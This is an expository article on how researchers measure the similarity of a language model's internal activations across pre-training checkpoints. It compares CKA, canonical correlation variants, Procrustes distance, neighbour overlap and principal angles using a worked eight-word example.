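# Similarity of a language model's representations across pre-training checkpoints, and when learned features stop changing

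## Checkpoints, activations and what it means for a feature to be stable

A language model learns by processing a very large body of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time. The longest part of this process is pre-training. Developers of some open models save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at different points during pre-training. Researchers run the same text through several checkpoints and measure how similar their internal vectors are, to find out when the model's features, the properties of text it represents, stop changing.

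Published estimates of when learned features stop changing range from the first few percent of pre-training to its final part. The estimates differ partly because studies compare different checkpoints and partly because they use different criteria for whether a feature has stayed the same.

### Pre-training and the learning rate

During pre-training, a language model receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens its loss is about 10.8. BERT-type models use the same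 loss, but they predict masked tokens from the text on both sides.

Each training step takes a batch of text, averages the loss over it and moves the weights slightly so as to lower that average. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Developers usually raise it from zero over a short warm-up and then let it fall. For the common cosine schedule, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives this formula, where *w* is the last warm-up step and *T* the last step of training:

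rate at step *t* = minimum + ½ (peak − minimum) × (1 + cos(π (*t* − *w*) / (*T* − *w*)))

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of open models trained this way, with a minimum learning rate of one tenth of the peak. The rate is about 99% of its peak at step 10,000 of 143,000, about 55% halfway through, and 10% at the end. Late updates are therefore small whether or not the model has more to learn. Other developers prefer a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a final phase.

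### Activations, directions and subspaces

Suppose a researcher feeds 1,000 tokens to Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of 2,048 numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The activations at one layer form a table of 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns, or *n* tokens by *d* dimensions in general. Running another checkpoint of the same model on the same text produces a second table of the same shape, with rows for the same tokens. Researchers compare the two checkpoints by comparing these tables, and the formulas they use vary mainly in which differences between the tables don't affect the result.

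The vectors usually come from the residual stream. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Attention layers move information between positions, MLP layers transform each position on its own, and both add their output to the token's running vector. As He, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Read Out*, the model then normalises the final vector and scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the vector's dot product with that token's row of the unembedding matrix, also called the readout.

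Most of the research assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a vector *v* whose dot product with the activation is large where the property is present and small where it is absent. A feature for plural nouns would give a high value on "students" and a low one on "student". In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) found a feature in Pythia-1B that responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". They used a crosscoder, a network that rebuilds the activations of several checkpoints from a few active entries of one shared dictionary of directions.

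Two or more directions span a subspace, the set of all their linear combinations. A property with many values, such as part of speech, often needs a subspace. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) that sorts tokens into ten word classes has one direction for each class, and it identifies the subspace those directions span.

### The public checkpoint suites

Studies of this kind need intermediate checkpoints, which few developers publish. A survey in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. Everything known about how features become stable comes from a handful of research models, most of them small.

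Biderman and colleagues designed the Pythia suite for this purpose. It has 154 checkpoints per model: one at step 0, before any training, ten at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, for roughly 300 billion in total. The original release has eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on a text collection called the Pile and once on a version of it without near-duplicates. All models trained on the same version see the same data in the same order, so differences between sizes cannot come from the data.

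A pattern in one model's checkpoints can still come from chance, because each model is a single run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new run has its own random seed, which changes the starting weights and the composition of the batches. The 45 new runs add about 7,000 checkpoints. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A researcher with only one of those two runs could not have known it was unusual.

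The main resource for masked-token models is MultiBERTs. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base 25 times, for two million steps each. They saved 28 intermediate checkpoints from each of five runs, every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 steps after that, so there are none between the start of training and step 20,000.

The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are larger, and their training runs are far longer. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, released hundreds of checkpoints of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on at least 2 trillion tokens. Later OLMo models train in stages. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers of OLMo 2 planned a cosine decay of the learning rate over 5 trillion tokens, then switched to new data mixtures for a "mid-training" stage in which the rate falls linearly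 to zero. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, add a third stage for long documents and publish checkpoints from all three. Checkpoints from early training are unevenly available. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a separate release of OLMo 2 1B that has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000, but He and colleagues chose not to use Olmo 3 because it has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000.

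### From steps to shares of training

Papers date events in training by step, by tokens processed or by share of the run, and a step number is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the run. The table converts three round numbers between these measures. The last step numbers for the OLMo models come from the checkpoint lists in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). They cover only the first and longest stage of training.

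| Model | Last step | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 143,000 | 0.7% | 7% | 70% |
| MultiBERTs | 2,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1,907,359 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 928,646 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1,413,814 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 656,000 | 0.15% | 1.5% | 15% |

Expressing a checkpoint's date as a share of the training run makes runs comparable, but it hides how much text the model has seen. Pythia at step 1,000 and Olmo 3 7B at step 10,000 are both 0.7% of the way through training, but Pythia has seen about 2 billion tokens and Olmo about 42 billion. This matters if some events happen at a fixed token count. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that Pythia's step 1,000 is close to the 2.5 billion tokens at which induction heads (attention components that continue a repeated pattern) formed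 in earlier work. That count is 0.8% of Pythia's run and 0.04% of Olmo 3 7B's, so two studies could report percentages twenty times apart for the same event, even if it happened after the same amount of text.

A checkpoint partway through a long run also differs from the final model of a shorter run. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models trained to completion on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at those counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints perform worse than the finished models because their learning rate has not yet come down. "Seven percent of training" therefore describes a point on one planned schedule, and a run planned to stop there would have produced a different model.

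### Three ways to pair checkpoints

With *m* checkpoints and a similarity measure, a researcher could score every pair and fill an *m*-by-*m* grid, but many studies compute only one strip of it.

One common choice is to compare each checkpoint with the final one. Xu and colleagues do this for individual features, taking the cosine similarity between a feature's direction at each checkpoint and its final direction. The resulting curve shows how far the model is from its final state. It must reach 1 at the end because the final checkpoint is compared with itself, so some levelling-off near the top is hard to avoid. The endpoint is also somewhat arbitrary. Biderman and colleagues stopped training Pythia at 300 billion tokens to match two earlier model families, GPT-3 and OPT, and a longer run would have produced a different final state. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) instead measures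 how far OLMo 2 1B's checkpoints are from the untrained model.

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one gives a rate of change instead. Van der Wal and colleagues do this for the angles between the subspaces of successive probes, and He and colleagues do it for the readout. The scores depend on how far apart the saved checkpoints are, and they don't determine the total change. For example, suppose a direction turns by 2° between each checkpoint and the next, 45 times. The scores are the same whichever way each turn goes, but the total change is not. If every turn continues the last, the direction ends at 90° to where it began, with no component left along the original. If each turn is in a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, it ends about 13° from where it began.

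The full grid distinguishes these cases because it contains both strips and everything between them. Bayazit and colleagues computed it for activations from the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each, and looked for points in training where the pattern shifts. In OLMo-1B, they found that accuracy on grammatical tests mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, while the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. The full grid takes more computation than either strip. Pythia's 154 checkpoints, for example, require 11,781 comparisons for the grid and 153 for a strip.

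### Four senses of stability

Whichever pairs a study compares, it has to decide what would count as no change. Take the feature for plural nouns, and suppose that at some checkpoint two coordinates matter, one for plural and one for human. "Students" sits at (1, 1), "cats" at (1, 0), "student" at (0, 1) and "cat" at (0, 0). The plural direction is (1, 0). At a later checkpoint, four different things may have stayed as they were:

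- the arrangement of the inputs, meaning the distances and angles between the words' vectors;
- the subspace, here the plane in which the words differ;
- the individual direction, (1, 0);
- the meaning, that is, which words the feature responds to.

Suppose training rotates the whole plane by 90°. "Students" moves to (−1, 1), "cats" to (0, 1) and "student" to (−1, 0), while "cat" stays at the origin. The distances between the words don't change, and the words stay in the same plane. The direction that separates plurals from singulars is now (0, 1), at a right angle to the old one, but it still picks out "cats" and "students". A researcher who kept using (1, 0) would find that it now separates humans from animals, and might conclude that the feature had changed its meaning. If the rotation instead moves the words into two coordinates they did not use before, the subspace changes too, but the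 arrangement of the words and the meaning of the feature stay the same.

The arrangement can also change when the plural feature does not. Suppose the human coordinate is stretched fivefold and the plural coordinate stays the same. "Students", which used to be equally far from "cats" and "student", is now five times as far from "cats" as from "student".

A feature's meaning can also change while its direction stays the same. Early in training, the feature might respond to a final "s" rather than to plural number, so that "gas" scores 1 and "children" scores 0. Later training might swap the two scores while the direction remains (1, 0). A result from Pythia-1B makes this plausible. One of the entries that Bayazit and colleagues found in that model responds to the word ending "-ists", and it mattered for subject–verb agreement mainly at the checkpoints of 1 and 4 billion tokens, much less at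 286 billion. In a real layer, a few words moving along one direction out of 2,048 would hardly change the arrangement of the rest, so a similarity score for the whole layer could stay close to 1.

| What training does | Arrangement | Subspace | Direction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the plane within itself | same | same | changed | same |
| Turns the words into new coordinates | same | changed | changed | same |
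| Stretches the human coordinate | changed | same | same | same |
| Swaps "gas" and "children" | changed, but barely in a full layer | same | same | changed |

Xu and colleagues followed features through the checkpoints of Pythia-410M and found many whose direction kept drifting after the words that activate them had stopped changing. In other features, the meaning shifted to a new word or broadened to a concept.

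A vector can even move without affecting the model's output. He et al. give an exact example. Before the readout, the model multiplies each coordinate of the final vector by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Doubling the gain and offset for one coordinate, and halving that coordinate in every row of the readout, leaves all the scores unchanged, although the rows now point in different directions. A researcher would record a change by tracking those rows but not by tracking the model's predictions.

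## How the similarity of two checkpoints is calculated

Let *X* and *Y* be the tables of activations from two checkpoints, with one row per token and one column per dimension. A similarity measure reduces the pair to a single number or a few angles. Every measure gives a perfect score to some pairs of tables that differ, so the choice of measure limits which changes a study can find.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, sort more than thirty measures by the transformations that leave their scores unchanged. Four kinds matter for checkpoints:

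- an offset, which adds the same vector to every activation;
- overall scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same number;
- a rotation, which preserves all distances and angles between activations (reflections and reorderings of the coordinates count as rotations here);
- an invertible linear map, which may also stretch some directions more than others, provided that another matrix can undo it.

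A score that is unaffected by rotation cannot distinguish a checkpoint from a rotated copy of itself, however much text the researcher uses.

### Eight words in three dimensions

A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. It has eight tokens, which are "students", "cats", "student" and "cat", each with and without a capital letter. At checkpoint A, the first coordinate is 10 for plurals and −10 for singulars, the second is 1 for humans and −1 for animals, and the third is always 0. The tokens "Students" and "students" are therefore both at (10, 1, 0), and "cats" is at (10, −1, 0). The plural feature has a variance of 100, the human feature has a variance of 1, and the two are independent.

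By checkpoint B, training has erased the human feature and added an unrelated feature of the same size on the third axis, with a value of 1 for a capital letter and −1 for a lowercase one. The other original feature, plural, is unchanged. "Students" is now at (10, 0, 1), while "students" and "cats" are both at (10, 0, −1).

### Centering

Most measures first subtract each column's mean over the tokens from that column, which removes any offset between the two checkpoints. In matrix form, this multiplies the table by *H* = *I* − (1/*n*)**11**ᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of *n* ones.

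The vectors for the eight words already have a mean of zero, so centering doesn't change them. But suppose the first coordinate were 10 for every word at both checkpoints, instead of 10 or −10. It would no longer distinguish the words, and the only remaining difference between them at checkpoint A would be gone by checkpoint B. Centering would lower the alignment score described in the next section from 0.9999 to 0, because it removes the shared constant that would otherwise dominate every dot product.

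### Centered kernel alignment

Linear CKA compares the tokens with each other inside each checkpoint, and only then compares the checkpoints. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. It takes three steps:

1. Center both tables.
2. Compute the dot product of every pair of tokens in *X*, which gives an *n*-by-*n* table *XX*ᵀ, and do the same for *Y*.
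3. Treat the two *n*-by-*n* tables as two long lists of numbers and take the cosine between them.

At checkpoint A, "students" has a dot product of 101 with "Students" and 99 with "cats". At checkpoint B, the two values are swapped. Every entry in both tables is within 1 of either 100 or −100, so the lists are nearly parallel and the swap hardly affects their cosine.

The *n*-by-*n* tables become unmanageable for large samples. A million tokens would need a trillion entries. Kornblith and colleagues use an identity that gives the same score from tables with one row and one column per dimension:

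CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For the eight words, *X*ᵀ*X* has 800 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Y*ᵀ*Y* has the same two numbers in different places, and *Y*ᵀ*X* has a single non-zero entry, 800. The CKA is therefore 640,000 / 640,064, or about 0.9999. If both features had variance 1, the same replacement would give a CKA of 0.5.

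A feature's size matters so much because it enters the formula several times. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA as a sum over pairs of principal directions, one from each checkpoint, weighting each pair by the product of its two variances. The plural feature is ten times as large as the human feature, so its variance is a hundred times as large and its weight ten thousand times as large. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as a measure of the angle between the two tables of dot products. A CKA of 0.9999 corresponds to an angle of 0.8°, and a CKA of 0.5 to 60°.

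Rotation does not affect CKA because it preserves the dot products between tokens. CKA therefore cannot detect that every feature has changed direction if they all rotated together. Scaling all features equally does not affect CKA either, because the scale factor cancels in the fraction, but stretching some features more than others does. If two features start with equal variance and training stretches one of them fivefold, CKA falls to 0.73.

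### Canonical correlation, SVCCA and projection weighting

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) uses the columns of the tables. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats each coordinate of a layer as a vector of its responses to the text, with one entry per token. The layer is then the subspace that these vectors span, which contains every pattern over the tokens that a weighted sum of the coordinates can produce.

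CCA finds the weighted sum of *X*'s columns and the weighted sum of *Y*'s columns that correlate most strongly. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then repeats this step, requiring the new sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until one of the tables has no dimensions left. For the eight words, the plural pattern exists at both checkpoints, so ρ₁ is 1. The remaining patterns, human at one checkpoint and capital-letter at the other, are uncorrelated, so ρ₂ is 0. The mean of the two correlations is 0.5, regardless of the patterns' variances.

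Applying an invertible linear map to the activations doesn't change these correlations, because the weights used to compute them can compensate for it. In the fivefold stretch, where CKA was 0.73, both canonical correlations stay at 1. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property because the next layer of a network multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, which could undo any such map and leave the output unchanged.

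Kornblith and colleagues object to measures that are unchanged by every invertible linear transformation of the representations, for two reasons. First, they prove that when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, such a measure gives the same score to every table of full rank. This can happen with a sample of 1,000 tokens in Pythia-1B's 2,048 dimensions. If the tokens' vectors are linearly independent, weighted sums of the coordinates can produce any pattern over the tokens, so every meaningful canonical correlation between any two checkpoints is 1, even if one of them is the untrained model. Second, training depends on scale. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance, so a measure that ignores variance leaves out something that affects what the model learns next.

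SVCCA restores some of the scale information by keeping only the largest principal directions of each table, enough to explain 99% of the variance. It then averages the canonical correlations between the two reduced tables. Raghu and colleagues explain the need for this with an example of three layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C each have 200, including the 50 from A, and the other 150 are noise in B but useful signal in C. Plain CCA gives the same correlations for A and B as for A and C, although A summarises B well and C badly.

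SVCCA can depend on whether researchers apply the 99% cut-off to variances or to singular values. In the eight-word example, the plural feature explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%. A researcher who applies the cut-off to variances therefore discards the human and capital-letter features before the comparison, and SVCCA is 1. The formula in the appendix of Raghu and colleagues' paper applies the cut-off to singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. The plural feature's share is then 10/11, or 91%, so the formula keeps the human and capital-letter features, and SVCCA is 0.5.

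Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cut-off with weights. They had noticed that many canonical correlations kept changing long after a network's performance had settled, and suspected that these belonged to noise. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives each correlation the weight

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨*h*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ⟩|

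where *h*ᵢ is the *i*-th canonical pattern in *X*, scaled to length 1, and *x*ⱼ is the *j*-th column of *X*. A pattern that accounts for much of the layer's activity gets a large weight. The weights come only from *X*, so exchanging the two checkpoints can change the score. Rotating *X* can change it too, because the formula adds up absolute values coordinate by coordinate.

PWCCA for the eight words is 10/11, or 0.91. A related measure that Kornblith and colleagues consider is the share of *X*'s variance that a linear regression on *Y* can predict, which is 100/101, or 0.99. Plain CCA, PWCCA, regression and CKA all average the same two correlations here, 1 for the plural feature and 0 for the human feature. They weight the plural feature 1, 10, 100 and 10,000 times as heavily as the human feature, respectively, so their scores are 0.5, 0.91, 0.99 and 0.9999. The right weights depend on the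 purpose of the study. Heavy weights can be justified for studying the bulk of the activations, but they are unreliable for studying when rare or faint features settle.

CKA became the usual choice partly because of a test in which Kornblith and colleagues trained ten identical image networks from different random seeds. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA found it 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 15.1% for SVCCA, 11.1% for PWCCA and 1.4% for mean canonical correlation. But in transformers, the architecture of the language models discussed here, all the measures passed the test, and the mean of the squared canonical correlations did slightly better than linear CKA.

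### Procrustes distance and the cosine of matching activations

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis rotates one table until it fits the other as closely as possible, then measures the misfit that remains:

distance = min over rotations *Q* of ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖ = √(‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖\*)

The last term uses the nuclear norm, ‖·‖\*, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Rotating a table does not change the distance, but shifting or rescaling it does, so researchers usually center both tables first and divide each by its own norm. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses the square of this distance, which lies between 0 and 2 after this scaling. The squared distance is 0.02 for the eight words and would be 1 for two features of equal variance.

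Procrustes distance is useful for a series of checkpoints because, unlike CKA scores, the distances between successive checkpoints add up to an upper limit on the distance between the first and last. This holds because Procrustes distance is a metric, as Klabunde and colleagues note. For example, if the distances between successive checkpoints late in training add up to 0.1, the model's activations at the start and end of that period differ by at most 0.1, apart from rotation.

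The simplest comparison skips the rotation and takes the cosine between each token's activation at one checkpoint and the same token's activation at the other:

cosine for token *i* = *x*ᵢ · *y*ᵢ / (‖*x*ᵢ‖ × ‖*y*ᵢ‖)

A researcher then averages the cosines over tokens. The length of each activation doesn't affect the result, but an offset, a rotation or an uneven stretch can. A large offset that both checkpoints share can keep the cosine near 1 even when the features change. In the eight-word example, the cosine is 100/101, or 0.99, for every token. Klabunde and colleagues also describe an aligned version, in which the researcher first applies the best Procrustes rotation to one table. This version gives each token a separate score, so it can show which words have moved relative to the rest.

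### Nearest-neighbour overlap

The measures so far combine all the tokens at once, and most of them depend mainly on large distances. A neighbourhood measure uses only each token's nearest neighbours. For each token, the researcher lists the *k* nearest neighbours at each checkpoint, usually by cosine similarity, and divides the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. If each list has ten tokens and they share five, the overlap is 5/15, or a third. The layer's score is the average overlap across tokens.

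The choice of *k* determines the scale at which the overlap detects a change. With *k* = 1, the overlap for the eight words is 0. The nearest neighbour of "students" is "Students" at checkpoint A, where the two share a point, and "cats" at checkpoint B. All eight words change nearest neighbours, although CKA is 0.9999. The plural feature splits the words into two distant groups, and only the weaker feature determines which words are close within each group. With *k* = 3, the overlap is 1, because the three nearest neighbours of "students" are the other three plurals at both checkpoints.

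The neighbour lists stay the same under rotation, overall scaling, and any stretching or bending that preserves each token's nearest neighbours. Overlap therefore cannot detect two groups of words drifting further apart. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for a hybrid, CKNNA, which computes CKA only over pairs of tokens that are among each other's *k* nearest neighbours at both checkpoints. CKNNA still uses the dot products, so the plural feature still dominates, and with *k* = 3 the score for the eight words is again 0.9999.

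### Principal angles

Principal angles compare two subspaces of activation space. The researcher has to choose the subspaces first, for example by taking the largest principal directions of each table. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, train a probe for a linguistic task at each checkpoint and use the subspace that its weights span. Given two matrices *A* and *B* whose columns span the two subspaces, the calculation has four steps:

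1. Find an orthonormal basis for each subspace, meaning a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it. Call the bases *Q*_A and *Q*_B.
2. Multiply them to get *M* = *Q*_Aᵀ*Q*_B, which holds the cosine between every vector in one basis and every vector in the other.
3. Compute the singular values of *M*, which lie between 0 and 1.
4. Take the arccosine of each singular value.

The first angle is the smallest between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. For the eight words, the first subspace contains axes 1 and 2 and the second contains axes 1 and 3. *M* has a single 1 and three zeros, so its singular values are 1 and 0, and the angles are 0° and 90°. The angles don't depend on the variances, so the lost feature counts as much as the one that stayed.

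When two checkpoints are close together, the last step can be inaccurate, because the cosine hardly changes near 0° and so determines a small angle poorly (Björck and Golub, 1973, *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*). In single-precision arithmetic, the cosine of any angle below about 0.02° rounds to 1. Björck and Golub instead subtract from one basis its projection onto the other subspace. The singular values of the remainder are the sines of the angles, and sines change fastest near 0°.

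Once a researcher has the two subspaces, calculating the angles between them does not require the tokens. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose this method because they wanted to compare probes for different tasks, trained on different texts, whereas SVCCA requires the same inputs on both sides. The drawback is that changes within the subspace do not affect the angles. Features can turn within it, grow, shrink or come to respond to different words while every angle stays at 0°.

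### Two axes, one calculation

Canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces that the columns of the two tables span, as Björck and Golub explain. Those subspaces lie in a space with one axis per token, whereas Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measure angles in a space with one axis per dimension of the activation.

Similarity measures differ in which parts of the singular value decomposition they depend on. The decomposition factors a centered table of activations as *X* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where the columns of *U* are patterns over the tokens, the columns of *V* are directions in activation space, and Σ holds the size of each pattern. Canonical correlations depend only on *U*, and principal angles between the subspaces that the activations occupy depend only on *V*. CKA, Procrustes distance and nearest-neighbour overlap depend on *U* and Σ. The cosine of matching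 activations depends on all three.

In one variation on the eight-word example, the human feature remains but moves from the second axis to the third. In another, capitalisation replaces the human feature on the second axis.

| Change between the checkpoints | Canonical correlations | Principal angles |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation replaces the human feature and uses a new axis | 1 and 0 | 0° and 90° |
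| The human feature moves to a new axis | 1 and 1 | 0° and 90° |
| Capitalisation replaces the human feature on its old axis | 1 and 0 | 0° and 0° |

Researchers cannot determine from principal angles alone whether a feature has moved or disappeared, or from canonical correlations alone whether a new feature took over an old direction or added a new one.

### A rotation within the plane

Suppose instead that no feature disappears, and that training turns the cloud of activations at checkpoint A by 60° within its own plane. "Students" moves from (10, 1, 0) to about (4.1, 9.2, 0). As with the 90° turn in the previous section, the arrangement and the subspace stay the same, so CKA is 1 and both principal angles are 0°. But the cosine between each activation and its value before the turn is 0.5.

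| Measure | Weaker feature replaced, variances 100 and 1 | Feature replaced, equal variances | Cloud turned by 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is identical, 2 the maximum) | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
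| Principal angles | 0° and 90° | 0° and 90° | 0° and 0° |
| Cosine of matching activations | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The cosine is 0.5 in both of the last two columns, even though the model has lost half of what it represented about the words in one case and nothing in the other. CKA distinguishes these two cases, but its scores for the rotation and the loss of the weaker feature are nearly the same.

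### Why one training run allows stricter measures

Researchers developed most of these measures to compare models trained from different random seeds, which need not use the same coordinates. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with the weights that connect to them, doesn't change the network's outputs, and the seed determines which of the many equivalent orderings a model ends up with. Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare image networks and found that the later layers of networks trained on correct labels were more similar to each other than those of networks trained on shuffled labels. Cosine and Euclidean distance did not show this difference, because each network had learned a different linear transformation of a similar solution.

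Two checkpoints from the same run have corresponding coordinates. The weights at step 20,000 are the weights at step 10,000 plus ten thousand small updates, and each layer writes to and reads from the same numbered coordinates of the residual stream throughout. A feature can still change direction, but the layers that use it must then change their weights to match. A direct cosine between *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ is therefore meaningful for these checkpoints, although it would mean little for two models trained from different random seeds.

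In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested copies of a single pre-trained BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned separately. They ran the early layers of one copy, passed the activations unaltered to the remaining layers of another, and measured accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Accuracy hardly fell when they switched copies in the early layers. Switching in later layers reduced it substantially only when the copies had learned different strategies for the task. This is evidence that the copies used the same coordinates, because otherwise every switch should have failed. However, fine-tuning is much shorter than pre-training, so we can infer little from this result about checkpoints from opposite ends of a long run.

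Müller-Eberstein and colleagues repeated the early part of pre-training for several MultiBERTs runs, using the original starting weights and similar but not identical text. The angles between the probes' subspaces in the new and original models were around 60°, within the range they found between checkpoints of a single run. Models with different seeds, trained on the same text, were more than 80° apart. Shared starting weights thus preserve some correspondence between coordinates even when the text differs, but it is only partial, since the cosine of 60° is 0.5.

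Whether rotation should count as change depends on what the comparison is for. A 60° rotation is a serious change for someone who wants to apply a probe from step 50,000 at step 100,000, because the probe's directions no longer match, but it is irrelevant to whether the model still distinguishes the same words. Within one run, a researcher can measure the change both including and excluding rotation, by computing the distance between the two tables before and after the best Procrustes rotation. In the 60° example, the squared distance between the normalised tables falls from 1 to 0, so the whole change was a rotation.

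Scores for a whole layer don't identify individual features. To track a feature, a researcher needs its direction at both checkpoints, from a probe or a learned dictionary. The cosine between the two directions tests whether the direction is stable, and the correlation between the feature's values on the same tokens tests whether its meaning is stable. The table below assumes that the activation matrices are centered for CKA, canonical correlation and Procrustes distance, and also normalised for Procrustes distance.

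| Measure | Changes that do not affect it | Sense of stability it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | offset, rotation, overall scale | arrangement, mainly of the strongest features |
| Procrustes distance | offset, rotation, overall scale | arrangement, with less weight on the strongest features |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | rotation, overall scale, anything that keeps the same neighbours | arrangement at close range |
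| Canonical correlation | offset, any invertible linear map | meaning, for all linearly readable features together |
| SVCCA | offset, rotation, overall scale, changes in the discarded directions | meaning, for the strongest features together |
| PWCCA | offset, overall scale | meaning, with more weight on strong features |
| Principal angles | any change within the subspace | subspace |
| Cosine of matching activations | the length of each activation | arrangement and coordinates together |
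| Cosine of a feature's two directions | the length of the direction vectors, the words the feature responds to | direction |
| Correlation of a feature's values on the same tokens | the feature's direction, offset and scale | meaning, for one feature |

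## What a similarity score can and cannot show

Two tables of independent random numbers, each with 500 rows and 2,048 columns, have a CKA of about 0.8. A researcher who finds 0.8 for two checkpoints of Pythia-1B on 500 tokens therefore can't tell from the number alone whether the model's features have settled. Several errors of this kind have known causes, and a simple test can detect most of them.

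### Too few tokens

The random tables score so high because CKA includes each token's dot product with itself. These products lie on the diagonal of each *n*-by-*n* table and equal the squared lengths of the tokens' vectors, so they are positive at every checkpoint, whatever the model has learned. For random vectors with variance 1 in each of 2,048 coordinates, a diagonal entry is about 2,048, while any other entry is typically about 45 or −45. With 1,000 tokens, the diagonal makes up two-thirds of the table's sum of squares, so two unrelated tables have a CKA of 0.67. With 10,000 tokens the CKA is 0.17, and with 100,000 it is 0.02.

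In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a random 1,024-by-1,024 table with unrelated random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. CKA rose with the number of columns. They also compared image networks with recordings from people who had looked at the same images. For one type of recording, shuffling the images made no difference to the score.

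Real activations vary along fewer directions than random numbers do, which lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average CKA after a random shuffle of one table's rows:

mean shuffled CKA = √(PR_X × PR_Y) / (*n* − 1)

PR is the participation ratio, or effective dimension. It is the square of the total variance, divided by the sum of the squared variances along each principal direction. It equals 1 if one direction has all the variance and *d* if *d* directions share it equally. Because the chance level depends on PR, it can change during training. Suppose the final checkpoint has an effective dimension of 100 and the researcher uses 1,000 tokens. The chance level is then 0.05 for an earlier checkpoint with an effective dimension of 25, and 0.20 for one with 400. This difference could account for part of the rise or fall in a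 CKA curve.

The remedy is to leave out the comparisons of tokens with themselves. Let *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ, and let *K̃* and *L̃* be the same tables with zeros on the diagonal. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, give the standard corrected estimator:

*h*(*K*, *L*) = [ tr(*K̃L̃*) + (**1**ᵀ*K̃***1**)(**1**ᵀ*L̃***1**) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2 **1**ᵀ*K̃L̃***1** / (*n* − 2) ] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

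debiased CKA = *h*(*K*, *L*) / √(*h*(*K*, *K*) × *h*(*L*, *L*))

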